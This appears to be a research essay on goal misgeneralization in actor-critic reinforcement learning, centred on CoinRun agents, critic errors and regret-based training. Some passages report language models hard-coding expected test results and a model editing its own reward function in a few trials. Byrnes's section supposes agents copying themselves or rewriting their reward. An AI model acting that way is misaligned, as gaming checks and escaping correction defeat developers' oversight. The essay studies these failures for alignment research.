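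The critic used in the best-of-32 experiment received the unchanged policy's features for the image and instruction, along with the robot's position and the proposed action. Those features therefore contained information that let a critic learn to rank actions better than the policy did. This is stronger evidence that the policy left information unused than a probe's accuracy alone would be, because using the information improved the robot's behaviour. But the critic had to learn how to use it, so the policy did not necessarily contain a finished estimate of return.

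### When the critic is wrong

Using a critic to select actions can raise the critic's score while lowering the return. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) shows this in a simple problem where an action's true value is the negative of the distance between its outcome and the goal. The paper used contrastive critics, which are trained to recognize the goals an action tends to lead to, to select among proposed actions. As the number of proposals grew, the selected action's score rose but its true value fell. A critic trained to estimate Q from rewards and later values still selected good actions.

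Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with the critic's slopes. When they calculated the slope at noisy, unfinished actions, on which the critic had never trained, they got actions that had higher Q values than QGF's but performed worse. So when consulting the critic lowers performance, the actor's original actions may have been better than the ones the critic rated higher.

Some critics also provide little information for choosing between actions. In *OVOGO* (2026), a critic trained only on returns barely distinguishes between actions in the same situation. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that PPO's critic is hardly better than chance at ranking possible next steps in mathematical reasoning tasks. If consulting such a critic doesn't help, that is little evidence of how much the actor has learned.

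### Familiar and unfamiliar states

An actor might match its critic in the states it trained on but not in new ones. Park and colleagues compared actors' actions with those of expert policies in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the actors reached on their own. They then let the agents keep learning by interacting with six tasks. In many of the tasks, the actors' actions moved closer to the experts' only in the states the actors reached on their own.

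Park and colleagues conclude that offline actors may already be very good in familiar states and fall short mainly in unfamiliar ones. But an error can stay the same and still be large, and an action can differ from the expert's without being worse. Their comparison of AWR and DDPG+BC also shows that poor use of the critic during training can greatly reduce performance.

They then adjusted each action at run time in the direction that raised the trained critic's estimate. This improved performance in many of eight tasks, often by a lot, and so did continuing to train the actor on the states it encountered. The critic's gradient evidently remained useful after the actor's training had ended. But the scores cover whole episodes, so they don't show whether the corrections helped mainly in unfamiliar states. When the actor and critic disagree in a new state, the critic may also be wrong about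 the reward. One CoinRun critic, for example, assigns a high value to a wall that its actor passes through.

Korniak and colleagues tested unfamiliar situations separately. Training on more tasks helped both OGPO and best-of-N sampling in new scenes and with new objects, and OGPO usually still did better. After training on 144 tasks, OGPO picked up atomizers, which were not among the training objects, in 58% of attempts, compared with 42% for best-of-N sampling. But OGPO succeeded with wine bottles, which were also new, in only 12% of attempts, well below the original policy, while best-of-N sampling reached 44%.

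Training the actor apparently damaged a skill that the unchanged policy still had. But the two methods trained their critics differently, so the wine-bottle result doesn't show that OGPO's actor failed to take better actions that its own critic rated higher. Selecting whichever of the OGPO actor's proposals that critic rates highest, separately for familiar and new objects, would test this directly.

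## What does this imply for goal misgeneralization?

An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal whether or not its actor estimates return, so goal misgeneralization doesn't by itself show how an actor chooses actions. It does show that a critic can be a poor guide to what its actor will do in new situations. In the best-known experiment, the actor and critic both generalized wrongly, but in different ways.

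### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

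Such an agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline, so the coin apparently had some influence on the actor even when it had never moved during training.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports similar failures in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game where chests earn rewards and each chest needs a key, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels reversed that ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up raised the agent's expected return. An actor that learned an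 internal estimate of return in those levels might therefore collect too many keys, but so might an actor that had only learned to pick them up.

The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under this definition, an agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for one following a fixed rule from observations to actions. Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they had generated in a small grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. A script that follows the shortest path to a fixed square would pass this test, so passing it doesn't require a learned estimate of return.

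### What the critic had learned

To find out whether the critic valued the coin, Langosco and colleagues averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Giving a high value to the end of a level with no coin there is clearly an error. It is harder to judge whether a critic is wrong when its estimates depend little on the coin, because V depends on the current policy, which often runs past a misplaced coin. Such a critic could therefore be roughly right about its actor's return, though probably by luck, since the coin was never misplaced in training.

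Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how much a slight change to each pixel of the image would change the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The direction of the effects was often hard to interpret, and dangerous buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, so they relied only on the size of the effects. They acknowledge that the coin might still affect the critic's estimate somewhat.

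In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account of the project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) used tools that Jacob Hilton and others had developed to study another CoinRun agent. In ordinary levels, those tools had shown that the coin raised the critic's estimate, and one of the features they identified clearly detected coins. In levels with moved coins, this effect mostly disappeared, and coins showed up in several features, some of which also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. The agent that Hilton and others had studied also ignored moved coins.

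In a comment on the 2021 post, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned what the maps showed about its network:

- The agent had trained on an older version of CoinRun with gray squares in the corner of the screen. The test levels lacked these squares, so they differed from training in more than the coin's position.
- The analysis used the modified levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effects. A coin feature with a weaker effect might have dropped out of the selection altogether. Hilton suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring them in the modified ones.
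- If the coin feature did have less effect, the early layers might be failing to detect the moved coin, or the later layers might be giving the detection less weight. He thought both were probably happening.
- The tools illustrate a feature with the images that activate it most. Coins can dominate those images even if the feature responds to them only weakly.

The early layers matter especially here because the actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' agents share their convolutional layers, with separate layers on top. If the shared layers don't detect a moved coin, neither the actor nor the critic can respond to it, whatever the actor has learned about return.

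### Through the wall

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. They reasoned that if the actor had generalized like the critic, the agent should stop at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. In the episode they plot, the critic's estimate peaks just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training.

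"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the critic in its CoinRun experiment had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The wall is an imperfect stand-in for the coin, and moving right is an imperfect stand-in for reaching the wall, so the paper describes the actor's goal as a proxy of a proxy. It also warns that an actor could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the true value function.

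The disagreement is real, but there are reasons to doubt that the actor learned its goal from the critic's. PPO trained the actor partly on sampled rewards, not to seek states with high V. In the training levels, moving right led to the coin, and touching the coin ended the episode. The agent therefore never had to decide what to do beyond the wall, and nothing in training favored stopping there.

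Even an actor that evaluated its actions accurately in training might go through the wall. The closest match to reaching the wall in training is the last step before the coin, where moving right immediately earns a reward of 10. Waiting one step first would be worth 9.99, given the γ of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used. The critic's estimate is high there because moving right earns the reward, so an actor that had learned the Q-values there would also move right at the wall. Only an agent that compared the critic's estimates before and after the wall would turn back.

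The result therefore rules out an actor that follows the critic's V at the wall, but not one that evaluates outcomes in its own way. The actor could move right out of habit, or because it has an internal estimate that rises towards the right-hand end. Experimenters could tell these apart by building levels in which the agent can reach the far right only by first taking a long, unfamiliar route to the left. An actor with a habit of moving right should get stuck. Success would be evidence that the destination guided the actor, but experimenters would still have to edit its activations to find out whether it estimated a return.

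### Four combinations of actor and critic

Suppose the coin is in an unfamiliar side passage and the usual end of the level is empty. Call the critic right if it gives a higher value to standing beside the coin than to standing at the empty end. The actor may or may not evaluate outcomes. If it does, its estimate needn't match the critic's. These combinations lead to different predictions:

| Critic | Actor evaluates outcomes? | Behaviour | Inspection | Retraining with moved coins |
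|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Reaches the coin if the actor's estimate also depends on coins | Editing the actor's estimate changes its route | Useful signal at once, and the lesson spreads widely |
| Right | No | Follows old habits past the coin | The critic responds to the coin, but the actor has no estimate to edit | Useful signal at once, but the lesson may stay local |
| Wrong | Yes | May pursue a wrong goal by new routes | The actor has an estimate to edit, which may differ from the critic's | Misleading signal at first, then the lesson spreads widely |
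| Wrong | No | Follows old habits and gets stuck where they don't fit | The critic misleads, and the actor has no estimate to edit | Misleading signal at first, and the lesson may stay local |

The CoinRun agent belongs in one of the rows with a wrong critic, but the published experiments don't show which. The Sokoban network, with its competing plans, is closer to an actor that evaluates outcomes. Whether an actor evaluates outcomes may be a matter of degree. Any agent that reliably reaches a moved coin must represent where the coin is, just as Allchin's agents rarely did well without tracking the hidden state, but representing its location isn't the same as estimating return.

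An actor that evaluates outcomes isn't necessarily safer than one that acts from habit, because it can find new ways to reach the wrong outcome, while a habitual actor is more likely to fail visibly. But an actor's estimate of return gives researchers something specific to correct.

Errors in the critic can also distort the actor's retraining. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 9 just before the permeable wall and 4 just beyond it, and the episode later ends without a reward. With λ = 0, passing through the wall has an advantage of 0.999 × 4 − 9, or about −5, and waiting at the wall has an advantage of about −0.01. The actor would therefore learn the critic's mistake and stay at the wall. With λ = 1, both actions have an advantage of −9, because neither leads to a reward. These experiments use λ = 0.95, which is between the two, so retraining could at first make the actor more like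 its mistaken critic.

### Is reward what the agent is after?

So far, the wrong goal has been a place or an object. Some researchers have expected reinforcement learning to produce agents that want the reward signal itself. Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its target. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognizing and carrying rubbish, and these needn't involve reward.

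One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. In CoinRun, it favoured reaching the end of the level.

*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) distinguishes seeking the reward signal from finding unintended ways to score well. A language model that hard-codes the expected test results instead of solving the problem might be doing only the second. Turner's test for a reward optimizer is whether it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. By his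 count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner originally thought that an agent was unlikely to pursue reward because early in training it wouldn't have learned about reward yet. He has become less confident in this part of the argument because language models have already learned the concept from their pretraining text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

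Turner's position is compatible with an actor that estimates return. A robot could estimate how much rubbish each plan would clear and choose the best plan without caring about the reward signal. Conversely, his test concerns choices, so an agent could count as a reward optimizer without any internal representation of reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes the narrower claim that a policy trained with current methods doesn't *necessarily* act to maximize the reward function, and the CoinRun agents are enough to establish this.

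### Are the critic's values the agent's preferences?

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd (2023) proposes looking for an agent's preferences in its critic. Herd suggests that human preferences may largely be estimates of future reward, produced by a brain system that works like a critic. If a similar system governed an artificial agent's plans, developers could read the agent's values there and even edit them. For example, they could prompt the agent to think about human flourishing, then raise the value the critic gives to the concepts active at that moment. Herd acknowledges that developers would still need to decide what the agent should value, find the right concepts in the network and prevent the values from drifting.

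A commenter on Herd's post objected that he doesn't prefer heroin, even though it would excite his reward system. He learned to avoid it from how his critic responded to other things during his life. On this account, his actor stores the information that he doesn't value heroin, and someone who studied only his reward circuitry would get his values wrong.

Herd replied that because the critic trained the actor, the critic still controls behavior, except for errors of generalization. He also argued that the critic is directly involved when people think ahead. Someone who imagines withdrawal and a ruined life gives those outcomes a very low value, which can outweigh the expected pleasure. Herd accepted that habits work differently, because a person can act on one without using the critic.

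For agents like those in CoinRun, the commenter's point is stronger than Herd's proposal. The question is about errors of generalization, and the critic's estimates gave the wrong prediction about the actor at the permeable wall every time. Herd's proposal makes more sense for an agent that uses its critic to choose between plans.

### When the agent consults its critic

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considers agents that use a model of the world to predict a plan's results and a learned value function to judge whether those results would be good. He is responding to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Their rewards would be based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and adjusted using the user's feedback.

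Byrnes describes goal misgeneralization in these agents as a gap between the value function and the reward function. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations, which an agent that invents new plans will often imagine. Normally, a disappointing reward corrects the value function after the agent carries out a plan. For some plans, such as copying itself to another computer or rewriting its reward function, the correction would come too late.

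Byrnes also uses addictive drugs as an example, but he attributes avoiding them to a different part of the system than Herd's commenter does. The reward function would score the drug highly, but the learned value function gives taking it a low value, and the value function determines the choice. Some people go further and take medication that blocks the drug's effects, which in Byrnes's terms means editing their reward function to agree with their value function. Most of us would approve of that, but a developer might not approve of an agent editing the reward function the developer had written.

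This disagreement is partly about words, because the commenter uses "critic" for something that would respond with pleasure if he took heroin, which is closer to what Byrnes calls the reward function. But it is also partly factual, and an experimenter could test that part in an artificial agent by changing the critic's estimate of an outcome and observing the agent's next choice, without any further training. The choice should change immediately if the agent plans with its critic, but not at all if it is a PPO agent with a separate actor.

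Consulting the critic wouldn't have solved the problem in CoinRun. A planner that maximized that critic's estimate would probably stop at the permeable wall, but it would have no more reason than the PPO actor to go for a moved coin. Its misgeneralization would be easier to trace, because its mistakes would follow from estimates that developers could inspect. But errors in those estimates would matter more, because they would affect behaviour directly.

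### Do retrained agents keep their old goals?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what agents prefer when they meet objects they haven't trained on. They used PPO to train 108 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Of these, 12 trained on only one object and 96 went on to train on a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

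Brown and Young tested whether a single score per object could explain an agent's choices. In their model, the log-odds of choosing object A over object B equal A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 88% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right for 89.7% of those pairs.

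Training did not require this consistency, since most of these objects had never appeared together. We would expect it if the actor gave each object something like a value. But an actor could also favour each colour and shape with a certain strength, without estimating the outcome of its choice. The scores also leave out each object's distance, which affects return. Like the action probabilities of a soft-optimal policy, they show only relative preferences.

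In two-stage training, agents continued to value features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object didn't have those features. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that learned to reach a red cross and then a red ring might pursue red things and place little value on rings.

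The agents' critics might not reveal these leftover preferences. If crosses never appear in the second stage, the critic can predict return perfectly there without reflecting the actor's remaining preference for crosses. Comparing the critic's estimates for each object with the scores from the actor's choices would show how far the two have diverged.

Predicting the leftover preferences from the training history may be more practical. Brown and Young simulate a few variables that represent an agent's preferences, and update them at each stage in whatever direction would earn more reward. With data from 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects, this model predicted behaviour well, even for types of training it hadn't been fitted to. However, which features most influence an agent's preferences can depend on the set-up. Shape generally mattered more than colour in these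 mazes, but colour mattered more for Langosco and colleagues' agent that preferred the yellow gem.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, their agents were much less likely to ignore a moved coin, and randomizing more levels helped further. Commenting on the 2021 post, adamShimi noted that 2% had cut the failure rate to about a third. He also asked why agents seemed to die or get stuck more often as the share of random coins rose, and suggested that they might have learned that moving right wasn't enough before they had the skill to do anything else.

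The effect is striking because even if an agent missed every randomly placed coin, its average return would fall by at most 0.2 out of 10. But the critic's initial estimate at the end of a level is nearly 10, so the few levels in which the end is empty produce large errors, while ordinary successes produce almost none. With a λ of 0.95, these errors affect the actor's training only for the last few dozen steps. The critic probably has to learn that an empty end has no value before the actor gets a clear signal at the moment it runs past the coin. If so, the random coins correct the actor partly by correcting the critic.

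*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes training on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 2% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so training might stop there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 95% of levels after deployment, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss exceeds 0.475.

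Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner. An adversary choosing training levels to maximize regret would show it only levels with the cheese elsewhere, so going to the corner would no longer be nearly optimal in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent sees the whole level and comes within 0.02 of minimizing its worst-case regret, its average return is within 0.02 of the best possible for any mixture of those levels. The theorem for ordinary training is weaker, since it shows that a policy with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal but doesn't show that training will find one. CoinRun agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels often did better than such a policy.

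In grid-world experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralization. Current methods that select levels by regret were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but didn't eliminate the problem. The guarantee for regret-based selection assumes that developers can create levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy goal, and that the reward is correct in those levels. It doesn't depend on whether the actor evaluates outcomes, because regret is calculated only from returns.

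The critic may still matter in practice, because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. A method that used the critic to estimate regret could overlook the levels the critic misjudges. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

If no available level separates the goals, developers need another sign that the agent is pursuing the wrong one. A disagreement between the actor and the critic, like the one at the permeable wall, could be one, but not when both make similar mistakes. When the CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin towards a solid wall, the critic's estimate rises as the agent approaches the end. If the estimate then stays at 9 while the agent waits there unrewarded, the critic's temporal-difference error is only about −0.01 per step.
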